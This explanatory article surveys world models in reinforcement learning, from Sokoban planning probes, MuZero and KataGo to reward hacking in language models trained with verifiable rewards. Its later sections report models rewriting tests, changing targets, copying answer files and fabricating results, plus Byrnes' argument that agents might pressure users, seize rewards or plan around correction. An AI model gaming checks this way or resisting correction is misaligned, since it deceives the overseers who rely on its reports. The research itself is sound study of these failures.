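The method provides limited evidence about model-free agents, for two reasons. First, researchers can certify an agent only if they already know the true transition probabilities or have good estimates of them, so the method is suited to auditing agents in a simulator. Second, the agents in these experiments planned with explicit models that the researchers had built from limited experience. The experiments therefore show that the method can distinguish accurate parts of a model from inaccurate ones, but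 not that a model-free agent has a model with such parts, though an implicit model would probably be most accurate where the agent had the most practice.

### Agents with only one reward

Most of the agents that failed in altered games had trained on a single reward and have no input for a goal, so the theorem about general agents does not apply to them. A researcher cannot ask a CoinRun agent, for example, to choose between two sequences of sub-goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that both theorems recover the model from how the policy responds to changes in an explicit label for the task or environment. The agents in the Atari tests received no such label.

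P-learning does not fill the gap, because it needs Q-values, which PPO and IMPALA agents do not learn. Even with Q-values, one reward may not be enough to identify the environment. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upwards, some environments cannot be identified from the Q-values for one reward, even if those Q-values cover every policy and discount factor.

An agent with one reward might still learn a model because it helps to earn that reward. Finding out requires looking inside the network.

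### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent called DRC, which performed about as well in Sokoban as agents that plan with an explicit model. Giving DRC extra time to compute, by showing it the first view of the board ten times before it made a move, raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

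Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might behave similarly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plans themselves. Their DRC agent trained for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. Its network has three memory layers, each storing 32 numbers per square, and updates the layers three times before each move.

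The researchers tested whether these numbers encode the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. For each, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that score each possible answer with a weighted sum of the 32 numbers. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little calculation of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted both facts much better than similar probes that received the board as input. Including the numbers for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the matching place on its internal grid.

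The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop. In one level, the network began with an obvious route for a box, dropped it when it proved impossible, and built a longer one. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several parts grew at the same time. The plans emerged during training along with the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

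A probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the numbers that represented a plan, and could make the agent form and carry out a different one. This is the strongest evidence that the plans influence the agent's moves. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent responds sensibly to these interventions comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection is weaker here because Bush and colleagues observed the response instead of assuming it.

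Other work supports their conclusion. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network contains a plan, which predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave the network more time to compute before an irreversible push. The researchers showed that training encourages this behavior. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the plans to particular channels of the network, many of which directly represent a tendency to move in one direction, either soon or much later.

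An agent can form a plan without having a complete model of its environment. The probes decode what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. The network also drops an impossible route, which suggests that it encodes some of the rules, such as where walls block a box. But none of this shows that it could predict the result of every push in every position, as a full transition function would.

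Sokoban may also reward planning more than most Atari games do. Its levels vary, so memorising a series of moves helps little, and many mistakes are permanent. In Pong, by contrast, an agent can win by following the opponent's paddle. DRC's repeated updates and grid-shaped memory are well suited to searching for a path.

### Is a brittle model to blame?

A brittle model can explain an agent's failure only if the agent contains that model and uses it. An outside algorithm may be able to decode a model that the agent never uses. Suppose the Q-learning agent in the nine-square maze has learned both goals. A researcher could then recover most of the map from its 56 Q-values. But if someone blocks the passage between C1 and C2, the agent still pushes against the wall when heading for C3, just as it did when it had learned only one goal.

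A researcher could extract the map from the agent's table, mark the passage as closed and calculate a new route. The agent cannot do this because it only looks up the largest Q-value for its current goal. Similarly, the Reacher agents had no way to receive a velocity as a goal, so a separate planner had to use the recovered model to reach one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a competent policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

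An agent that uses its model can still fail after a change, because an accurate model of the old environment is wrong about the new one. A perfect model of ordinary Freeway predicts that the cars will keep moving, so it would be wrong in a version where they stop. The FourRooms and Reacher tests gave the planner new goals but kept the dynamics the same, so they do not show how well implicit models work after such changes. The high correlation between return and model accuracy in Reacher therefore provides little evidence about robustness.

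Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed one. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent that can predict how both will change can reach any goal without encoding whether one causes the other. The causal relationship matters once somebody holds one variable still, as HackAtari does with the opponent's paddle in Pong.

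Other failures do not seem to involve a model of the dynamics. An agent could encode the rules of Boxing perfectly and still lose when its boxer is recoloured red, because its network no longer recognises the boxer.

The brittle-model explanation is most plausible for agents such as DRC, whose internal plans influence their moves. Taufeeque and colleagues extended their trained network to Sokoban puzzles much larger than those it had trained on, which suggests that its plans don't depend on one board size. But larger puzzles have the same rules, so a better test would change a rule, for example by making a pushed box slide two squares, and check whether the decoded plans still followed the old one. If correcting the plans inside the network restored the agent's success, a brittle model would be a good explanation for the failure.

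The failure in Pong has a simpler explanation, because following the opponent's paddle requires no prediction of where the ball will go.

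## Would an explicit world model prevent these failures?

A researcher can sometimes extract a model of the environment from a model-free agent's Q-values, but the agent itself cannot plan with that model. A model-based agent has both a model and a planner, so it should cope better when the environment changes.

### One changed reward

An agent starts in a hall with one room on the left and another on the right. Each room contains a box, and opening either box ends the episode. The left box gives a reward of 10 and the right box gives 5. With γ = 0.9, a trained Q-learning agent has a value of 9 for going left from the hall and 4.5 for going right.

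An experimenter now empties the left box and puts the agent directly into the left room, where it opens the box and receives nothing. The experimenter then takes the agent back to the hall. With a learning rate of 1, the values are as follows.

| Action | Before the change | Q-learning, after the empty box | Planner, after the empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the right box | 5 | 5 | 5 |
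| Go left from the hall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Go right from the hall | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The Q-learning agent has corrected only the entry it used. Its value for going left is still 9, so it walks back to the empty box before lowering that value to 0. If the left room were ten moves away along a one-way corridor, the agent would waste ten trips, because each trip corrects one more entry. The planner stores the new reward, recalculates all the values, and turns right on its next trip.

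The planner still has to learn about the change, and it would also have gone left if nobody had shown it the empty box. A replay buffer can partly substitute for a model. If the agent was still learning and had stored an old move from the hall to the left room, it could train on that move again and lower the 9 to 0 without taking a step.

Psychologists use a similar test on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. They then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and watch whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. A rat that presses less seems to be using its knowledge of what the lever produces, while one that presses just as often is acting out of habit.

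In 2005 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that planned behaviour comes from model-based learning and habits from model-free learning. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* explains that in their account both systems run in parallel, and the one with the less uncertain prediction controls behaviour. Early in training that is the model-based system, so the animal changes its behaviour when the food loses its value. After long practice the model-free system takes over, and the animal no longer adjusts. One advantage of habits, as *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out, is that looking up a stored value takes far less computation than searching through possible futures.

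### New levels and new tasks

The planner in the hall had a perfect model of three rooms, but a planner for a video game has to learn its model from experience, and that model may fail in a new situation just as a policy does.

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level with a learned model. The model predicts rewards, values and the agent's own choice of action several steps ahead, but not the next image. MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions in the model and concentrates on the promising ones.

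*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent built to be as similar to it as possible. The two agents shared code, network architecture and method of replaying experience. They differed mainly in what the network learned to predict and in how the agent chose its actions. MuZero used search, while the Q-learning agent took the highest-valued action, with occasional random ones. Each agent trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games for 30 million frames. The scores below are for new levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest).

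| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also learns a model but does not plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also learns to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also learns to predict its own later internal states | 0.64 |

MuZero's lead over Q-learning is 0.14, and learning a model without planning accounts for 0.09 of it. Predicting what will happen seems to give the network a better description of the screen, which helps even an agent that doesn't plan. Planning may account for the other 0.05, but part of that could come from differences in how the agents choose actions, which made a large difference in Keshari's Procgen tests.

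The extra prediction tasks hardly improved on plain MuZero when the agent trained on ten levels, but improved on it substantially with 100 or more. So a model does not replace varied experience. As in other Procgen tests, the rules of each game stayed the same between training and testing.

Anand and colleagues then changed the task, using Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with its own reward function. The model helped, but MuZero still failed in most of its attempts at new tasks. After training on ten tasks, it succeeded in 97.6 per cent of its attempts at those tasks and 26.5 per cent at new ones, compared with 6.8 per cent for Q-learning on the new tasks. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 77.2 per cent of its attempts at the training tasks and 17.7 per cent at new ones, compared with 10.8 per cent for Q-learning on the new tasks.

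A new task changes the reward. The planner in the hall handled such a change easily, but it had seen the empty box. MuZero's model had learned to predict the rewards of the old tasks, and nobody gave it the new reward function. Anand and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the poor transfer. The agent gathered its experience while pursuing the training tasks, so its model may be inaccurate elsewhere, and the model may have learned mainly the features that mattered for those tasks.

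When the researchers let the agents practise the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1 per cent and Q-learning 80.1 per cent if they had first trained on the smaller set of tasks. If they had first trained on the larger set, Q-learning was slightly ahead, with 78.1 per cent to MuZero's 76.7 per cent.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined MuZero's learned model separately from the rest of the agent. The researchers trained MuZero on two small control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. From many states, they compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment would give.

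The predictions were very accurate over short sequences and got worse over longer ones, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner that relies on such a model may not identify a better policy when it evaluates one.

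MuZero partly avoids this problem because its policy network guides the search. At each simulated step, the search tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is how often the search has tried action a in that simulated state, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c sets the weight of the second term, the bonus. If the search has tried two actions equally often, and the policy gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01, the first action's bonus is 90 times as large. The search therefore stays close to what the agent usually does, where the model is most accurate.

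He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each simulated sequence with random play inside the model, so that good results could come only from the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than a search that used the exact rules.

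When the policy guided the search again, searching outperformed the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds largely because the model helps its networks represent values and policies better. This is consistent with the Q-learning agent's gain of 0.09 from a model it never used for planning.

These experiments did not change the environments, but they suggest why a model like MuZero's might not help after a change. An altered game may require actions that the agent seldom took in training, and the model's predictions are least reliable for those. A model that learns to predict images might have different weaknesses, which He and colleagues did not test.

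### Training a policy inside a model

An agent can also train inside a world model, as in Dreamer and Güzel, Jackson and colleagues' *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025). In the 2025 paper, the world model learned from a fixed set of recordings to generate the next image of a Procgen game. The recordings were of skilled, mediocre and random players, with a million steps from 200 levels of each game. The policy then trained entirely on episodes that the model generated.

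Güzel and colleagues compared this policy with six methods that learned from recordings without a world model. They also tested a version of their own method that picked practice episodes at random instead of using prioritised level replay, which picks episodes from which the agent still has much to learn. These are the average returns on new levels.

| Game | Best method without a model | World model, random practice | World model, chosen practice |
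|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The full method did best in every game, by 17 to 48 per cent, but with random practice the world model did about as well as the best method without one. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of practice episodes. Prioritised level replay, which makes that choice, also helps model-free agents that can practise in the real game. The world model still contributed, because it let the agent try new actions, which a recording does not allow.

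The best competitor was usually behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded players. The three methods based on Q-learning did much worse, with returns of 0.5 or less in Miner, so how well the world model compares depends on the competitor. The main text does not say that the networks were matched, so this is weaker evidence about models than the MuZero comparison. The return of 2.91 in Heist is also lower than the 3.15 that Keshari measured for a random player, although the two studies may have used different difficulty settings.

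The most useful experiment for the Atari failures would be to train Dreamer and PPO on ordinary Pong, then test both against the lazy opponent without further training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. *STORI* (2025) tested DreamerV3 and another model-based agent, STORM, on altered versions of four Atari games, but both agents had trained on those versions. It included no model-free agents because they would have needed much more computation to produce meaningful results.

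Other researchers have tried attacking world models. *WMAttack* (2026) searched for small changes to the screen image that would do the most damage to DreamerV3. Its measure of lost score reached 0.97 in Boxing and 0.88 in Breakout, but was 0 in Freeway. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), attacks could distort all four tested models' estimates of the current state and three models' predictions of what would happen next. The exception was r2Dreamer, whose predictor of future states receives no direct input from the image.

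A deliberate attack is a much harsher test than changing a boxer's color to red, and such attacks also work on networks without a world model. But they do show that learning to predict does not guarantee that an agent sees reliably.

### Exploiting errors in the model

A learned model can also contain loopholes that the real environment doesn't have. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model on 10,000 episodes of random play in a Doom game where monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. A small controller then learned to dodge the fireballs by playing only in the game that the model generated.

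In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. This is model exploitation, in which an agent chooses behaviour that scores well in an imperfect model and badly in reality.

The model predicts a range of possible next states and draws one at random. Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called the temperature to control how much these draws varied.

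| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which lasts 210 steps. More randomness made the tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge, but too much randomness made the model a poor training environment. The score inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

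The controller learned by an evolutionary algorithm, but other planners have a related weakness. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate a state to aim for and then plan how to reach it. Most of them treated every target they generated as reachable, including impossible ones. Adding a network that learned to reject unreachable targets improved several kinds of planning agent. Zhao also found that agents generalised better to unfamiliar tasks when they planned using only the few relevant parts of a scene. Planning can therefore help if something limits its errors.

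### Why an imperfect model is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing how two transition functions rank policies. Write J(π) for the return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Suppose, for example, that the agent in the nine-square maze stands in C1 and someone has blocked the passage to C2, but the agent's model still shows it as open. In the model, going straight up is worth 0.9 and going round by the left side is worth 0.59. In reality, going up is worth nothing and the left route is still worth 0.59, so the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

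The definition of hackable rewards has the same form, with two reward functions in place of two transition functions. But the proof for rewards does not apply to transition functions. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, because an early transition affects all the later ones.

The new proof uses the direction in which each return increases fastest as the policy's action probabilities change. If the two directions differ at some policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after that step in the wrong order. If the directions agree at every policy, the model ranks all policies in the same order as their real returns.

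A model is therefore exploitable on any set that contains a policy and all slight variations of it, unless the model ranks the policies in that set perfectly or either the predicted return or the real return is the same for all of them. The theorem about hackable rewards is a special case of the same result.

Every exploitable model corresponds to a hackable reward in the same environment, but some hackable rewards have no matching exploitable model. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, each policy's return is the same under every transition function. With a finite set of policies, a harmless proxy reward usually exists, but there is no such general guarantee for models.

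As with hackability, training may never find a wrongly ranked pair, and the difference in return may be trivial. The paper therefore also considers only pairs on which reality and the model disagree by more than ε in each direction. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as

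1 / (1 − γ) ≤ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The right-hand side is the safe horizon. If a designer will tolerate wrong rankings worth up to a tenth of the highest possible return, the model may misplace about 1.2 per cent of the probability at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.11 per cent at γ = 0.99. Agents commonly train with γ = 0.99, so the guarantee holds only if the model is very accurate.

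The guarantee also offers little protection after the environment changes. Blocking one passage in the maze makes one prediction entirely wrong, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The model may still predict every other square correctly, but the guarantee depends on the worst error. A real planner could do much better, especially if it never visits the blocked passage or if it corrects its model after the first collision.

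### Perfect rules and a wrong judgement

If errors in the model were the only problem, a planner with the exact rules should be safe. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches as MuZero does but uses the real rules of Go to work out the position after each move. A neural network, trained mostly on KataGo's games against itself, suggests moves and evaluates the positions where the search stops.

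In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the opponent still won 973 of 1,000 games. It won by making KataGo misjudge and then lose groups of stones that form a ring.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. The original opponent then won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 400 with search. But after more training, the opponent could beat the new network too, again by attacking a ring.

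*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on later networks that had trained on many more such positions. One new opponent won 91 per cent of its games against a KataGo network from the end of 2023 that examined 512 positions per move. It exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, but this attack worked less well when KataGo searched much more. A human expert can reproduce the attacks, so they don't depend on a machine's precision.

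KataGo predicts exactly how each move changes the board, so errors in its world model can't explain these losses. Its search can follow only a small fraction of possible games, and it relies on the network to choose which ones to follow and to evaluate the positions they reach. The network learned mostly from ordinary positions, and the opponents led KataGo into unusual ones. An exact model reduces the damage from a poor evaluation if the search is deep enough to reach the consequences, but it does not correct the evaluation.

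These opponents also trained solely to find weaknesses, so KataGo's record against them provides little evidence about how it would cope with an accidental change, such as a slightly larger board.

### A correct model with a flawed reward

Specification gaming is a different problem, because a better planner is also better at finding loopholes. In the toy boat race, an agent with an exact model will find the loophole if it looks far enough ahead. Finishing takes 11 steps, while circling brings the first reward at step 3 and another every two steps after that. The table shows what a planner with γ = 0.99 would choose at the fork if it counted only the rewards within its look-ahead.

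| Steps the planner looks ahead | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 0 | 0.98 to 3.80 | Circle |
| 11 to 22 | 9.04 | 4.71 to 8.97 | Finish |
| 23 or more | 9.04 | 9.77 or more | Circle |

A designer who tested this planner with a look-ahead of 20 steps would see it finish every race. With a look-ahead of 25 steps, it would circle instead, even with the same reward and model. A short horizon can protect against a loophole as well as errors in the model, but it also prevents the planner from pursuing anything that takes longer than the horizon.

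If the agent had never been to the lagoon, its learned model might not include it, and the agent would then miss the loophole until the model improved enough to include the lagoon.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) applies a similar argument to much more capable agents. He is responding to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In their proposal, rewards come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and a network adjusts how much each measurement counts according to the user's feedback.

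Byrnes argues that specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation would affect such agents with or without a world model. For example, if an agent meant to improve someone's fitness is rewarded for the steps a tracker records, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Feedback from the user doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the mix of measurements doesn't help if the agent can game every available mix.

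His argument about goal misgeneralisation is that a planner has to compare plans using a learned estimate of value, because the actual reward arrives only after it has acted. Training makes this estimate match the reward in familiar situations, but a planner that is good at inventing new plans will often consider unfamiliar ones, where the estimate may be wrong. Experience can correct it afterwards, but that would be too late for some plans, such as editing the planner's own reward function. KataGo's losses show that a learned estimate can fail this way even with an exact model, although KataGo was still trying to win.

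Designers currently deal with both failures by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. Byrnes agrees that this works and expects it to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

The strongest reply came from a commenter on his post, who argued that specification gaming also limits an agent's abilities. If an agent can earn reward by writing scientific papers that look good but are wrong, training on that reward will not produce a great scientist. AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, became superhuman in board games, where the reward for winning is hard to game. On this view, developers would have to solve much of the specification gaming problem before they could build an agent capable enough to be dangerous.

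Byrnes answered that people could withhold the reward until they were sure the work had succeeded, for instance until the money was in the bank. That would train a capable agent that cared only about the reward, and it would work until the agent could seize the reward for itself. The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would be slow and lose most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes replied that judging a result is often easy, since people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

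The commenter's argument is most convincing for flaws that spoil the agent's work, because developers have a reason to fix them. It is less convincing for a reward that gives good results in every situation the developers test, as the coin reward did until someone moved the coin. The two agreed that correcting and retraining agents will probably handle near-term problems. They disagreed about whether specification gaming would stall progress before agents could resist correction, and no experiment has tested that.

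## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same ways?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The model itself is the policy, because it gives every possible next token a probability. It usually receives a reward when the answer is complete. In much recent training, a program sets the reward by checking the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

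Developers use PPO for this, or a relative called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO learns an estimate of the return alongside the policy. GRPO does without one, as Çağatan and Zhao explain in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). It has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage of

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

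Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One passes the check and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempt more probable, whether the model solved the problem or cheated. If all eight attempts pass, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

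Both algorithms are model-free because they use only the tokens the language model wrote and the rewards that followed. When the language model only writes text, the transition function is trivial, since the next state is the old text plus one token. When it uses a tool such as web search, the reply comes from outside the language model, and neither algorithm trains it to predict that reply.

Language models differ from the game-playing agents mainly in how much they know before any reward arrives. The Q-learning agent in the maze starts with a table of zeros, whereas a language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, so it knows a good deal about the world, including how computer programs and their tests work. The boat in the toy race could find the lagoon only by turning into it at random, but a language model can read a test file and work out what would pass.

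### Exploits that training strengthens

The clearest evidence that training causes cheating comes from an experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) that changed only how answers were checked. The model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lenient checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A stricter checker renames all the trains and cars first. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0.

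The researchers trained two copies of a model from the OLMo 3 family, whose training methods are public, for about 500 steps each, one with the lenient checker and one with the strict checker. The first copy's scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its lenient score kept rising while its strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker. There was only one run per checker, but the size and timing of the gap are hard to attribute to chance.

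Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these problems to finished models and counted the answers that passed the lenient check but failed the strict one. Here are some of the results.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Hardest problems solved | Cheating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
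| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

They conclude that this form of cheating is specific to models trained with RLVR. No model without RLVR cheated this way, but only one of the three OLMo models with RLVR did, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the cheating answers. The comparison between the two larger OLMo models is more informative. OLMo 3.1 was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo 3, and only OLMo 3.1 cheated.

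Most of the cheating was on difficult problems, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO. GPT-5 mini also cheated more often at higher reasoning effort, with no cases at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where such behaviour starts. They gave a model an arithmetic game in which it must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file for its solution and a file with the test, and returns both. It is rewarded if the test passes, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or the problem. The researchers check the arithmetic separately and keep that result out of the training reward.

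Six of eight small models trained with GRPO got better at the game without learning to cheat. One of the other two, Qwen2.5-3B, came to cheat in about 60 per cent of its answers. When the task was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it reached 175 and then changed the target to 175.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a small model on answers from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, about 1.2 per cent of them by cheating. Models fine-tuned on these answers almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 96 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had not taught this model to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating answers before fine-tuning, the same training produced almost no cheating.

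A few examples can matter this much because training strengthens an exploit only after the model has tried it. If each training step covers 32 problems with eight attempts at each, a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts will cheat about 26 times in 100 steps. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The 3B model, which had seen no examples, changed the problem instead. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after the fine-tuning, so examples are not always enough.

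How soon cheating takes over during training depends on more than how often the model cheats at the start. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analysed 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole, and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts first became cheating. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it differed by chance between runs with the same settings. Cheating took over sooner with more attempts per problem, and going from easy problems to hard ones made the cheating worse. The change may also start earlier than it appears to, since *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that training on an exploitable reward strengthens an internal precursor before the cheating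 becomes visible.

What a language model learns from one loophole can carry over to other tasks, unlike the boat's habit of circling. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests the model could see, they measured the share that passed by cheating, for example by storing the expected answers instead of calculating them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share rose from 4 per cent before any of their training to 41 per cent after it. Storing answers was a different trick from the one some models had learned in the arithmetic game, which was to rewrite a test. Another language model judged which solutions involved cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

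### A boat race in text

Çağatan and Zhao made text versions of a set of small grid worlds designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents. One is a boat race in which some squares give a reward when the boat enters them in the right direction. The designer wants the boat to complete laps, but it can also collect the reward by moving onto one of these squares and back again, as in the toy version of CoastRunners. A hidden score measures real progress around the track.

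Four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all did badly before training, then learned to step back and forth when trained with GRPO. The two largest earned a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, while a boat that completes laps can reach a hidden score of nearly 50. The researchers say the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and so never tried a full lap. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, a bonus for randomness and more precise credit for individual moves, but none prevented the failures it was meant to fix.

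However, their own results suggest a simpler explanation for the boat race. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned a reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. If the training episodes were equally long, training would have done little to favor full laps, even if a model tried one. The competence explanation also fits poorly with how badly the models did before training.

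Absent Supervisor, another of the grids, is a better example of a loophole. The designer never wants the agent to take a certain short path, but the path carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. After training, the largest model had a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its hidden score had risen a lot, so the model learned some of the intended task along with the exploit.

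*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models learned exploits in four other test environments. For example, models learned to falsely claim that their answers were correct and to alter a score they could edit.

### Exploits that need no practice

A language model can also cheat on a task it has never trained on. In one game, o4-mini's prompt included the test and a statement that only a passing test would earn a reward. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes changed the test so that the test always passed. Nobody had asked it to cheat or rewarded it for cheating in this game.

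*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for such behaviour. The models used tools to do longer jobs that could be solved honestly, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. Their weights did not change during the tests, so practice on these tasks cannot explain what they did.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight tool calls, but o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that already contained the answers, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the program that would check its submission, found that the program never loaded the classifier, and made up plausible results.

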